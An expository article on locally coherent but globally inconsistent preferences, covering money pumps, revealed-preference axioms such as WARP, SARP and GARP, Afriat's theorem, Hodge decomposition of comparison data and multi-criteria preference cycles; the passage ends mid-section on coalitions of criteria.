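# Locally coherent but globally inconsistent preferences, and how trades reveal them

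## What it means for preferences to be consistent

In decision theory and economics, an agent has a preference when it ranks one thing above another. Standard theories of rational choice assume that all of an agent's preferences fit into a single ranking from best to worst. Sometimes the preferences do not fit, even though each one looks sensible and no two contradict each other outright. The conflict then appears only across a larger group of comparisons, so an observer who checks the preferences a few at a time will miss it.

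The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She would pay 10 cents to trade any of these stamps for one she prefers. When she brings A to a dealer, he offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she pays 10 cents each time. She leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less. Philosophers and economists call such a series of trades a money pump.

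No three numbers can represent her preferences. Let u(A), u(B) and u(C) be scores, with a higher score for a stamp she prefers. Her preference for A over B requires u(A) > u(B), and her preference for B over C requires u(B) > u(C), so u(A) > u(C). But she also prefers C to A, which requires u(C) > u(A). Scores can match any two of her three preferences (3, 2 and 1 match A over B and B over C), but they will then contradict the remaining one.

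Yet each swap is unremarkable on its own. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a case from 1955 about an academic who can choose between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic would give up $500 for the next title up, and so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But an extra $1,000 matters more to the academic than the difference in title between full and assistant professor, so the academic prefers the assistant professorship to the full one.

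### Basic terms

- An option is anything the agent can choose or hold: a stamp, a basket of groceries, a bet, a payment of $100 next March.
- A strict preference ranks one option above another. The collector would rather have A than B.
- Indifference ranks two options equally. A shopper does not care which of two identical bottles of water she gets.
- An incomplete preference is the absence of both: the agent neither prefers one option nor ranks the two equally. Someone may be unable to say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.
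- Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk satisfies it by preferring tea to milk.
- A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, C over A.
- A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for milk.

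Indifference and incomplete preference are easy to confuse, but adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes them. If the collector is indifferent between two stamps, adding a dime to one makes him prefer it. Someone who cannot compare the pyramids with the panda will still have no preference after a dime is added to either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the basic theorem on when a utility function exists. For a finite set of options, numbers can represent an agent's preferences, with equal numbers for indifference, exactly when those preferences are transitive and complete (the agent can compare every pair). One way to find the numbers is to score each option by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as every option counted in B's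 score, so A's score is no lower. If A is strictly better, A also gets a point for being at least as good as itself, which B does not get because B is worse than A. Only the order of the scores matters, so 300, 2 and 1 represent the tea drinker's preferences as well as 3, 2 and 1 do.

Incomplete preferences can still be consistent. A person who cannot compare two options may have preferences that fit some ranking of all the options, and often several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey on this point. In his view, rational preferences can have gaps, as long as the gaps could be filled without violating transitivity.

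### Local coherence and global consistency

Preferences are globally consistent when a single ranking of all the options, ties allowed, fits every preference. They are locally coherent when no small part of them contains a contradiction, but this definition must also specify what counts as a small part. The collector's preferences are coherent within each pair of stamps, since she never prefers both A to B and B to A, but no single ranking fits her preferences among all three.

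Checking triples may not be enough either. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and has never compared A with C or B with D. Any three of these options involve only two of the preferences, which cannot conflict, but all four options form a cycle. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) constructs four purchases with this pattern, where any three fit a single ranking but all four do not. The same pattern appears in statistics. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) studies how to rank items such as films from incomplete ratings. It calls a contradiction local when it lies within a triangle of three items, and has a separate category for data that are "locally acyclic but globally cyclic".

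The small part need not be a set of options at all. Three senses of "local" matter in the research on this subject:

- Within each pair or triple of options. The collector and the academic are coherent in pairs and inconsistent in threes.
- Within each date. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, and also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. These preferences fit one ranking today. But if the person is just as impatient when day 50 arrives, they will then want the single apple at once, and the ranking of that day will contradict today's. This is a reversal over time.
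- Within each way of asking. A person may choose one bet over another and yet, when someone asks for a selling price, put the higher price on the bet they turned down. The choices may be orderly among themselves, and so may the prices, while the two orders disagree.

The last sense is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a finished ranking and merely report it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, some psychologists hold that people construct a preference when asked for it, so how they are asked helps shape the answer.

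A single small cycle makes preferences globally inconsistent, however orderly the rest are. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who have no agreed order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all place the delicacies above the fast food. A rough ranking of the two groups would work well, though no exact ranking of the six dishes exists. Global consistency concerns only the order of preferences, so their strengths can conflict without breaking it. In an example from *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021), a buyer considers price twice as important as speed, speed three times as important as looks, and price only three times as important as looks. The first two ratios imply that price should be six times as important as looks, but all three comparisons fit the order price, speed, looks, so the buyer's preferences are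 globally consistent.

### What choices reveal

An observer cannot see how a person ranks options, only that she took one option when another was available, or accepted one trade and refused the next. A preference inferred from such choices is called a revealed preference. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the method. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another is cheaper reveals a preference for the basket she buys. If she later buys the other basket when the first is cheaper, her two purchases conflict. Economists test for such conflicts with conditions such as the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which covers pairs of purchases, and the generalized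 axiom (GARP), which covers chains of any length.

The two purchases conflict only if one stable preference produced both, which the record cannot show. For their tests to rule anything out, economists must also add a further premise, for instance that shoppers prefer more goods to fewer. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything at any price, so without such a premise every possible record is compatible with some preference.

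The observer must also know what the person took the options to be. Someone who picks up a bottle of vinegar thinking it is wine has not revealed a taste for vinegar. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the method needs this much knowledge of the agent's mind but argues that it is still defensible. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, goes further and calls the idea that choices could be consistent or inconsistent by themselves "essentially confused", because the verdict always depends on something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. One can accept Sen's premise and still run the tests. A failed test then shows that the choices and the observer's assumptions are jointly inconsistent, but not which of them to give up.

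### Rival explanations

Four explanations other than inconsistent preferences can account for a contradictory record.

The person may have misread a price, lost track of earlier answers or pressed the wrong key. The form can also force a wrong answer. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* mentions scales that run from 1 to 9, and a person who finds A four times as important as B, and B four times as important as C, cannot enter 16 for A over C on such a scale.

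A person's tastes or circumstances may have changed between one choice and the next. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a diner who orders cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather. An observer who ignores the weather will see a reversal. Appetite varies with blood sugar over a few hours, and tastes change over a lifetime. In such cases the person may have had a consistent ranking at every moment, but not the same one throughout.

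Indifference or an incomplete preference can also look like a cycle, because a person who has to choose between two options will take one even if she prefers neither. Suppose she is indifferent between A, B and C and tosses a coon for each of the three pairs. Two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so a quarter of such people would appear to have cyclic preferences while having no strict preferences. Requiring payment helps to rule out indifference, because an indifferent person has no reason to give up 10 cents for a swap. Gustafsson argues that a strict preference must come with some margin, and so with a willingness to pay at least a tiny amount. Payment is a weaker safeguard against incomplete preferences, because someone who cannot rank two stamps may still be unable to rank them when one costs a dime more.

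Finally, the observer may have described the options too coarsely. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss Sen's example of a guest who takes a pear when the fruit tray holds several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two. The guest likes apples better but thinks it rude to take the last one. The contradiction disappears once the observer lists "an apple" and "the last apple" as separate options. In an older example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner offered steak or fish orders fish, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. The diner reasons that only good restaurants serve such dishes, and that a good restaurant can be trusted with a steak. A contributor to the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* remarks that someone who pays to go from A to B to C and back may like the round trip. The same might be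 true of the stamp collector, in which case her real options would be whole histories and her choices could be consistent.

This last explanation is the hardest to limit. The philosopher John Broome holds that if the alternatives on offer change how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include that fact. Applied without limit, this advice removes every contradiction, because "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" can always be treated as different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes the worry that consistency would then rule nothing out. One response is to count only differences that an agent could reasonably care about, or only those that give a simple account of the agent's behaviour as a whole. The difference in the last apple example passes easily, since people avoid rudeness in many other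 settings too, but a difference introduced only to explain away one awkward choice does not.

Contradictory records are therefore easy to find but hard to interpret. Can an agent's preferences be coherent in every small part yet fit no single ranking, even when error, change, indifference and poor description are ruled out? Jiang and colleagues believe they can. They write that cycles need not come from error or noise, and that even one person can have them when judging by several criteria at once. If such agents exist, how could an observer recognise one from its choices and trades alone?

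## When passing every small check guarantees overall consistency

An observer rarely sees all of an agent's preferences. The record may hold a few dozen choices between pairs of options, or a household's purchases on eight occasions, and the observer checks these a few at a time. Whether passing every small check guarantees overall consistency depends on which comparisons the record contains. Mathematicians and economists have worked out exact conditions for direct comparisons between options and for purchases at known prices.

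### Complete comparisons

Suppose an agent strictly prefers one option to the other in every pair from a finite set, and an observer knows all of these preferences. The observer can then rule out cycles by checking every triple, because preferences that contain any cycle must contain a cycle of three options.

To see why, suppose the shortest cycle has four or more options: A over B, B over C, C over D, and so on back to A. The agent must also have a preference between A and C. If it prefers C, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it prefers A, leaving out B gives a cycle with one option fewer. In both cases there is a cycle shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. A cycle of two is also impossible, since nobody strictly prefers A to B and B to A at once, so the shortest cycle has exactly three options.

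The result still holds if the agent is indifferent between some options. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, point out that transitivity involves only three options at a time, so complete preferences are transitive exactly when they are transitive within every set of three. With ties allowed, a cycle is a chain of preferences or ties that returns to its start and includes at least one strict preference. For example, an agent has a cycle if it prefers A to B but is indifferent between C and each of them.

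For ten stamps there are 45 pairs and 120 triples. The observer can count the cyclic triples without checking each one by using a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith, which Jiang and colleagues quote. For each of the n options, the observer takes the number of options the agent ranks below it, subtracts the number the agent ranks above it, and squares the result. If S is the sum of these squares, the number of cyclic triples is n(n² − 1)/24 − S/8. When three stamps form a cycle, each wins once and loses once, so S is 0 and the formula gives 1. When they are in a consistent order, the differences are 2, 0 and −2, so S is 8 and the formula gives 0.

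Ten options can form at most 40 cyclic triples. An agent with no preferences who tossed a coin for every pair would produce 30 on average. A count of one or two looks more like a ranking with a small flaw.

An agent can have cyclic preferences among some options and still rank the others consistently. Livson and Prokopenko contrast two cases with four options. In one, the cycle runs through all four, so no option is best. In the other, three options form a cycle but the agent prefers the fourth to each of them, so an observer can still predict what it will choose when all four are on offer.

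The triangle argument also shows that an agent can pass every check on triples and still be inconsistent only if there are pairs it cannot compare, meaning that it neither ranks the two options nor treats them as tied. If the agent can compare every pair, any inconsistency appears in some triple, and an observer who has not found it has not asked about the right pair.

### Missing comparisons

This guarantee no longer holds when some comparisons are missing. In the four-option ring from the previous section, A is preferred to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but A is never compared with C, nor B with D.

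Offering the agent one more choice, between A and C, reveals an intransitive triple. If the agent takes A, then A, C and D form a cycle, because it prefers A to C, C to D and D to A. If it takes C, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it is indifferent, both triples are intransitive.

Longer rings need only a few more questions if the observer uses each answer to choose the next question. In a ring of ten options, asking about two opposite options leaves a cycle of six, whichever way the answer goes. A second question of the same kind reduces the cycle to four, and a third reduces it to three.

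These questions work only if the agent has an answer. Someone who can neither rank A and C nor call them equal may decline to choose, and the ring then persists with no contradictory triple. Forcing a choice would complete a triple without revealing a preference.

### Strengths of preference

An observer who also knows how strongly the agent prefers one option to another can apply a more demanding test. Let x(A,B) be the strength of the preference for A over B, with a minus sign if the agent prefers B, so that x(B,A) = −x(A,B). The strengths fit a set of scores if x(A,B) = s(A) − s(B) for every pair that the agent has compared. Round any triangle, strengths that fit scores must add up to zero:

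x(A,B) + x(B,C) + x(C,A) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0.

Jiang and colleagues call strengths locally consistent if this sum is zero for every triangle of compared options, and globally consistent if one set of scores fits them all. Both conditions are stricter than having a consistent order. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 5, B to C by 4, and A to C by 3. The order A, B, C fits all three preferences, but the sum around the triangle is 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, so the strengths meet neither condition.

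Their main tool is the Hodge decomposition, a result from geometry that they apply to networks of comparisons. It splits any set of strengths, in exactly one way, into three parts:

- The gradient part consists of differences between scores. It contains whatever ranking there is in the data.
- The curl part consists of cycles inside triangles of compared options.
- The harmonic part adds up to zero round every triangle but not round some larger ring.

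The names come from the study of flows, where water can run downhill or circulate. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, shows that the decomposition needs only linear algebra. The decomposition follows from the fact just used, that score differences always cancel around a triangle.

In the example with strengths 5, 4 and 3, the sum of 6 spreads evenly over the three links, so the curl part is a cycle of strength 2 from A to B to C and back to A. Subtracting it leaves A over B by 3, B over C by 2, and A over C by 5, which fits the scores 5, 2 and 0. There is no larger ring, so the harmonic part is zero. The squared strengths sum to 38 for the gradient part and 12 for the curl part, which together equal the 50 for the original strengths. Scores therefore account for 76% of the data by this measure. Jiang and colleagues use the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.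 The smaller the remainder, the more trustworthy the ranking.

The scores minimise the sum of squared errors, and a computer can find them quickly. When the data cover every pair equally, an option's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, divided by the number of options. For A this is (5 + 3)/3, or 8/3. For B and C it is −1/3 and −7/3, so the gaps are again 3 and 2. Looking for the order that reverses the fewest comparisons would be a more obvious approach, but no known method finds it quickly for every large set of data.

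### The ring with strengths

If each preference in the ring (A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A) has a strength of 1, the four strengths add up to 4, but the four score differences along the ring must add up to zero. The squared error is the sum of (dᵢ − 1)² over the four differences d₁ to d₄. Since the differences add up to zero, this equals 4 plus the sum of their squares. The error is smallest when every difference is zero, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and explain none of the preferences. The data also contain no triangles, so the curl part is zero and the whole pattern is harmonic.

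Suppose the observer now asks about A and C, and the agent prefers A to C by t, which may be negative. The sum round A, B and C is 1 + 1 − t, or 2 − t. The sum round A, C and D is t + 1 + 1, or 2 + t. The two sums add up to 4 for any t, so they cannot both be zero. If t = 2, the sum round A, B and C is zero, and the whole discrepancy of 4 is in the triangle A, C, D.

The same cancellation explains a theorem that Jiang and colleagues prove. Each option is a point, each comparison is a line between two points, and each triangle of compared options is a filled-in surface. The resulting shape has a hole if there is a ring of lines that the triangles don't fill. If it has no holes, then strengths that add up to zero round every triangle fit a single set of scores. This is because the sum round a ring equals the sum over the triangles that fill it, since every inner line appears twice with opposite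 signs, so the ring adds up to zero if each triangle does. When the agent has compared every pair, there are no holes, so checking triangles is always enough.

Holes can be rare even when most of the raw data are missing. In the film ratings that Netflix released for a competition, Jiang and colleagues found that more than 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but fewer than 0.22% of film pairs had no viewer who had rated both. A network this dense is unlikely to have holes if its gaps are scattered at random. But these comparisons pool ratings from many viewers. A single person who answers twenty questions about fifteen options produces a much sparser network, in which a hole is a serious possibility.

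Jiang and colleagues also develop a practical parallel with foreign exchange. Exchange rates multiply, whereas preference strengths add, but taking logarithms of the rates turns the multiplication into addition. A set of prices for all the currencies corresponds to the scores. If every pair of currencies trades directly, and no one can profit by trading around a loop of three, then no one can profit from any longer loop.

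The guarantee fails when some markets are missing. Suppose one unit of currency A buys 1.1 units of B, one B buys 1.1 C, one C buys 1.1 D, and one D buys 1.1 A, but A does not trade with C, nor B with D. There are no loops of three currencies, yet trading around all four turns 100 units into about 146. If a market between A and C opens at any fixed rate of r units of C per unit of A, a loop through B multiplies the trader's money by 1.21/r and a loop through D multiplies it by 1.21r. The product of these factors is 1.4641, so at least one loop makes a profit of 21% or more.

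The decomposition measures how much inconsistency there is but does not identify a faulty comparison. In the ring of four, each link carries the same share of the harmonic part, and dropping any one link would restore consistency. Jiang and colleagues note that the harmonic part generally involves almost every comparison in the network. They suggest a separate calculation to find a small set of conflicting comparisons that an analyst could remove. That set might not contain the agent's mistakes, if there were any.

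### Order without strength

Most choices reveal only that the agent ranked A above B, not how close the decision was. Jiang and colleagues warn that their theorem has no counterpart for data that contain only rankings, and adding a fifth option is enough to show why.

If we add an option E to the ring, and the agent prefers each of A, B, C and D to it, the record contains four complete triangles, each made of E and two neighbours in the ring. All four are transitive. In the triangle A, B, E, for example, the agent prefers A to B, B to E, and A to E. The triangles fill the ring, with E in the middle, so there is no hole. But the agent still prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

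Measuring the strength of each preference would have exposed the cycle. For the triangle A, B, E to add up to zero, the agent must prefer A to E by 1 more than it prefers B to E. It must also prefer B to E by 1 more than it prefers C to E, and so on round the ring. After four steps, the preference for A over E would have to be stronger than itself by 4. A ranking can hide this contradiction because it shows only that an option is better than E, not by how much.

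For strict orders, the observer needs a different condition on the set of compared pairs. Every ring of four or more options must have a shortcut, meaning a comparison between two options that are not neighbours in the ring. This condition is sufficient because the proof that a cycle can always be shortened to three options uses nothing else. It is also necessary, because if some ring has no shortcut, an agent could have cyclic preferences around it and rank every other option below it in a consistent order, and all the triangles on record would be transitive.

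E doesn't help because it gives a path between A and C without comparing them. An observer may therefore add new options to an experiment, collect many more transitive triples, and still learn nothing about the original ring. The observer would learn more by asking about A and C than from any number of further comparisons with E.

### WARP, SARP and GARP

A purchase reveals more than a choice between two options, because a shopper who spends $8 on one basket of goods has passed over every other basket that $8 would have bought. Buying X directly reveals a preference for X over Y if Y would have cost no more, and a strict preference if Y would have cost less.

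Three conditions, or axioms, rule out contradictions in a record of such purchases:

- The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) holds if no two different baskets are each directly revealed preferred to the other.
- The strong axiom (SARP) holds if no chain of directly revealed preferences, of any length, leads through different baskets back to its start.
- The generalized axiom (GARP) holds if no chain of directly revealed preferences that returns to its start includes a strict one.

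SARP and GARP differ in how they treat ties. Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each, and a shopper with $4 buys four apples one week and four pears the next. She could have afforded either basket each week, so her purchases violate WARP and SARP. They satisfy GARP, because neither basket was cheaper and she may be indifferent between them.

Samuelson introduced WARP in 1938 and showed that any shopper who follows a stable preference, with a single best basket at each set of prices, must satisfy it. Whether satisfying WARP was also enough to guarantee such a preference remained open for some years. *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities* (Peters and Wakker, 1996) recounts how Ville in 1946 and Houthakker in 1950 showed that SARP, which excludes cycles of every length, was the condition needed.

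The central result for finite records is Afriat's theorem of 1967. As Dziewulski and colleagues state it, a record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good makes each purchase the best the shopper could afford. The theorem also guarantees that this function can be continuous and concave, meaning that an even mixture of two baskets is worth at least the average of their values. A finite record that passes GARP therefore can never refute continuity or concavity.

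A shopper with such a utility function must satisfy GARP. Each revealed preference in a chain means that the basket she bought has at least as much utility as the one she passed over, and a strict preference means that it has more. A chain that broke GARP would therefore require some basket to have more utility than itself, which is impossible.

The converse is the surprising half. For every purchase t, the proof finds a utility level u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which acts as the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. These numbers must satisfy the following inequality for every two purchases s and t:

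u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at the prices of t].

Given such numbers, we can define the utility of any basket by putting it in place of s and taking the lowest value of the right-hand side over all purchases t. By the inequality, basket t itself has utility u(t). Any basket the shopper could have afforded at the prices of t has a cost difference of zero or less, so its utility is at most u(t). Every observed purchase was therefore a best choice. The hard part of the proof is showing that such numbers exist whenever GARP holds, but a computer can search for them with standard methods.

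### Three purchases that agree in pairs

A check on pairs can miss an inconsistency, as a constructed example shows. A shopper spends $8 in each of three weeks, choosing among bread, cheese and fruit. Basket X is two units of bread and two of fruit, basket Y is two of bread and two of cheese, and basket Z is two of cheese and two of fruit.

| Week | Price of bread, cheese, fruit | Bought | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
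|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, $2, $3 | X | $8 | $6 | $10 |
| 2 | $3, $1, $2 | Y | $10 | $8 | $6 |
| 3 | $2, $3, $1 | Z | $6 | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper bought X when Y was cheaper, so she revealed a strict preference for X over Y. In week 2 she bought Y, but X cost more than she spent, so this purchase does not contradict the first. Likewise, she bought Y when Z was cheaper and Z when X was cheaper, and she never revealed the opposite of either preference. Every pair satisfies WARP. Together, however, the purchases reveal a preference for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which violates both SARP and GARP.

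Afriat's inequalities confirm that no utility function of the required kind exists. Each basket in the cycle costs $2 less than the one the shopper bought instead, so u(Y) ≤ u(X) − 2λ(1), u(Z) ≤ u(Y) − 2λ(2), and u(X) ≤ u(Z) − 2λ(3). Adding the three inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves 0 ≤ −2[λ(1) + λ(2) + λ(3)], which is false because the λs are positive.

According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a record like this, with a longer cycle but no contradictory pair, fits some complete preference, so the shopper may well be able to compare any two baskets. That preference cannot also be transitive if it stayed the same in all three weeks. GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists measure the size of a failure with other tools, such as the critical cost efficiency index and the money pump index.

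### How long a hidden cycle can be

In the example, checking triples of purchases reveals an inconsistency that checking pairs misses. Samuelson asked in 1953 whether checking groups of some fixed size, perhaps five or ten purchases, is always enough. The answer depends on the number of goods.

When a shopper chooses between only two goods, checking every pair of choices is enough to guarantee overall consistency. Rose proved in 1958 that any record of such choices that satisfies WARP also satisfies SARP. Gale showed in 1960 that this fails for three goods. He constructed a rule for what a shopper buys at every set of prices and every income that satisfies WARP but violates SARP.

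Shafer answered Samuelson's question for three goods in 1977 by showing that, for any length, there is a shopper whose shortest cycle is longer. An observer could check every group of a hundred purchases such a shopper could make and find no contradiction, because the shortest cycle might take 101. Peters and Wakker extended the result to any number of goods above two by adding new goods to an existing pattern of demand without changing the length of the shortest cycle.

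The triangle argument does not prevent this, because purchase records have gaps. If each of two baskets was too expensive on the day the shopper bought the other, the record has no direct comparison between them, just as there was none between A and C in the ring. Unlike the experimenter with the ring, an economist with old shopping records cannot go back and ask. A record can still be checked for long cycles, because the shortest cycle in a record of 50 purchases can be no longer than 50, and a test of GARP covers chains of every length at once.

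### When prices make the check on pairs sufficient

Gale and Shafer's results show that hidden cycles are possible, but not whether real prices ever allow them. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2018), in *Transitivity of preferences*, found the exact condition for ruling them out. It depends only on prices and total spending, so an economist can check it before looking at what anyone bought.

The condition applies to prices divided by the shopper's total spending on each occasion, so that every budget equals 1. Three of these adjusted price lists meet the condition if some weighted average of two of them is at least as high as the remaining list for every good, or at most as high for every good. If every triple of price lists meets the condition, any purchases that satisfy WARP also satisfy SARP. If some triple fails it, a shopper could buy baskets at those three price lists that satisfy WARP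 but violate SARP.

A cycle of three shows how the condition works. Suppose a shopper buys X at price list 1, Y at list 2 and Z at list 3, and reveals X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Suppose also that list 1 is no higher than some average of lists 2 and 3. Z costs 1 at list 3, where she bought it, and at most 1 at list 2, since she revealed a preference for Y over it. It therefore costs at most 1 at the average, and so at most 1 at list 1. She could have afforded Z when she bought X, so she revealed X over Z as well as Z over X, which is a contradictory pair within the cycle.

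With two goods the condition always holds, which gives another proof of Rose's result. If one list is at least as high as another for both goods, the condition is met. Otherwise, when the three lists are ordered from the lowest to the highest price of the first good, the price of the second good falls. Some average of the two outer lists then has the same price for the first good as the middle list. Its price for the second good must be higher, lower or the same, and the condition holds in each case.

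The bread, cheese and fruit prices fail the condition, as they must. Any average of the week 2 and week 3 prices is higher than the week 1 price for bread (at least $2, against $1) but lower for fruit (at most $2, against $3). Averaging any other two weeks also makes one good more expensive and another cheaper than in the remaining week.

Cherchye and colleagues applied the condition to two sets of real data. The first was a Spanish survey of 1,585 households, with eight observations of each household's spending on 15 kinds of nondurable goods. The prices met the condition for 69.34% of the households. The second covered 25 years of British data, from 1975 to 1999, with goods in three broad categories and the average income for each year. Only about 55 of the 2,300 triples of price lists (2.39%) failed the condition.

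Given the prices they faced, more than two thirds of the Spanish households could not have shown a cycle in which every pair of choices satisfies WARP, whatever they preferred, so finding no such cycle among them is not evidence that their preferences are transitive. An economist who wants to test transitivity separately from WARP has to look at households whose prices fail the condition, or design an experiment with prices like those in the example.

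A small failure of the condition can also have large effects. Cherchye and colleagues construct a set of price lists that meets the condition, then add one that breaks it. With the right baskets, the extra purchase completes a cycle through every observation, and no smaller cycle exists. The 2.39% failure rate among British triples therefore doesn't limit how long a hidden cycle in those data could be.

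An older way to justify checking only pairs was to treat many goods as two. If the prices within each of two groups of goods always rise and fall in proportion, each group behaves like a single good and Rose's result applies. None of the 1,585 Spanish households faced prices that met even a looser version of this requirement. The same condition on triples of price lists also determines when checking pairs is enough for GARP, provided that the shopper buys some of every good.

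### Choices from other menus

People often choose from menus, such as the dishes at a restaurant or the candidates on a ballot, rather than from single pairs or budgets. WARP also applies to these choices, so someone who takes A when B is available should never take B when A is available. Whether this check is sufficient depends on which collection of menus it covers.

With three options, whether satisfying WARP guarantees overall consistency depends on whether the agent ever chooses from all three at once. Suppose someone is offered two options at a time and chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices satisfy WARP because each pair is offered only once. If the person is then offered all three, any choice violates WARP: taking A contradicts the choice of C over A, taking B contradicts the choice of A over B, and taking C contradicts the choice of B over C. The same argument applies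 to any cycle of three options.

*How Strong Is The Weak Axiom?* (Caradonna, 2018) gives the general condition under which a collection of menus lets the check on pairs (WARP) guarantee overall consistency. Roughly, for every circuit that menus could form, the collection must contain other menus that provide a way to break it. Very small collections meet the condition because they contain too few comparisons for a cycle, and very large ones because they contain the menus that expose cycles. Collections in between can fail, so adding data can make the check less reliable before it becomes reliable again. A later version, *How Strong is the Weak Axiom* (Caradonna, 2022), also identifies the collections for which WARP is enough once the choices within each of certain small groups of menus are known to be consistent.

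In *The Leveling Axiom*, Sandroni and Katz (2023) independently reached a similar result for agents who face restrictions on what they may choose. For three options, they require that an agent who may choose freely within each pair may also choose freely among all three. For longer cycles, they require a menu that provides a shortcut between two options that are not neighbours in the cycle, and that permits nothing from outside the menus already involved. This shortcut is similar to the one that makes triangles sufficient for orders.

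Their main application is the law. Suppose a bystander could take a third party's medicine to save two people in urgent need. Nobody, one person, or both could get the medicine. Sandroni and Katz argue that, in suitable circumstances, the law permits either outcome when only two of the three are possible. When all three are possible, it forbids taking the medicine and saving only one person, because anyone who infringes someone's rights in an emergency must do as much good as the infringement allows. A law-abiding bystander therefore never has a free choice among all three, and could have cyclic preferences, act on them in every pair, and never violate WARP.

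An experimenter who designs the menus can avoid this gap by offering all three options together as well as in pairs. But as the previous section showed, people may see an option differently when the alternatives change, as the diner did on learning that the kitchen served frog's legs. A contradiction between a choice from two options and a choice from three could therefore come from the change of menu. That explanation is less plausible for a cycle in which every choice is between two options.

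## How one agent can be consistent in every pair and inconsistent overall

An agent can have a good reason for every preference in a cycle. Economists and philosophers have described several kinds of such agents. Some philosophers doubt that these agents exist, and think a better description of the options or the agent would remove the cycle.

### Several criteria in one head

Suppose an agent judges three options by three criteria. From best to worst, the options rank A, B, C on criterion 1; B, C, A on criterion 2; and C, A, B on criterion 3. Between any two options, the agent prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two criteria.

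- Criteria 1 and 3 favour A over B.
- Criteria 1 and 2 favour B over C.
- Criteria 2 and 3 favour C over A.

The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each criterion gives a consistent ranking and the agent applies the same rule every time. The agent never contradicts itself within a pair, because two of the three criteria cannot favour A over B while two favour B over A. In eighteenth-century France, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in votes by a group whose members each had a consistent ranking.

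In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward retells a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing between three apartments she can afford.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | a skyline, a lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. Each time, two advantages outweigh one drawback. Her preferences can form a cycle because she counts the advantages without considering how large they are. If she instead put a dollar value on each apartment's size, view and commute, the totals would rank all three.

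However, counting criteria does not often produce cycles. If three criteria each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or one in 18, compared with one in four if a coin toss decides each pair.

A cycle can also build up over many small steps. In an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, which Edward also describes, a patient wears a device that passes electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each day the patient can earn £10,000 by moving up one setting. Nobody can feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so the patient always prefers to move up. Yet the patient would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with £10 million.

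If the patient can compare every pair of settings, the result on triples from the previous section applies. Some setting must be the lowest one that the patient likes less than 0. The patient prefers this setting to the one just below it, and likes the one below at least as much as 0. These two settings and 0 form an intransitive triple, which an observer who asks only about neighbouring settings will never find.

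### Coalitions of criteria

Majority rule is a special case of a more general model. The agent has several utility functions, one for each criterion or mood, and certain groups of them, called coalitions, can decide a comparison. The agent finds x at least as good as y if every member of at least one coalition gives x at least as high a score as y. As a formula, the agent's preference between x and y depends on the number

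r(x,y) = max over coalitions U of [min over members u of U of (u(x) − u(y))].

The minimum selects the member of each coalition least favourable to x, and the maximum then selects the coalition most favourable to x by that measure. The agent finds x at least as good as y when r(x,y) is zero or more.

A set of coalitions is coherent if every two of them share a member. With three criteria and majority rule, the smallest coalitions that form a majority are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and any two of these share a member.

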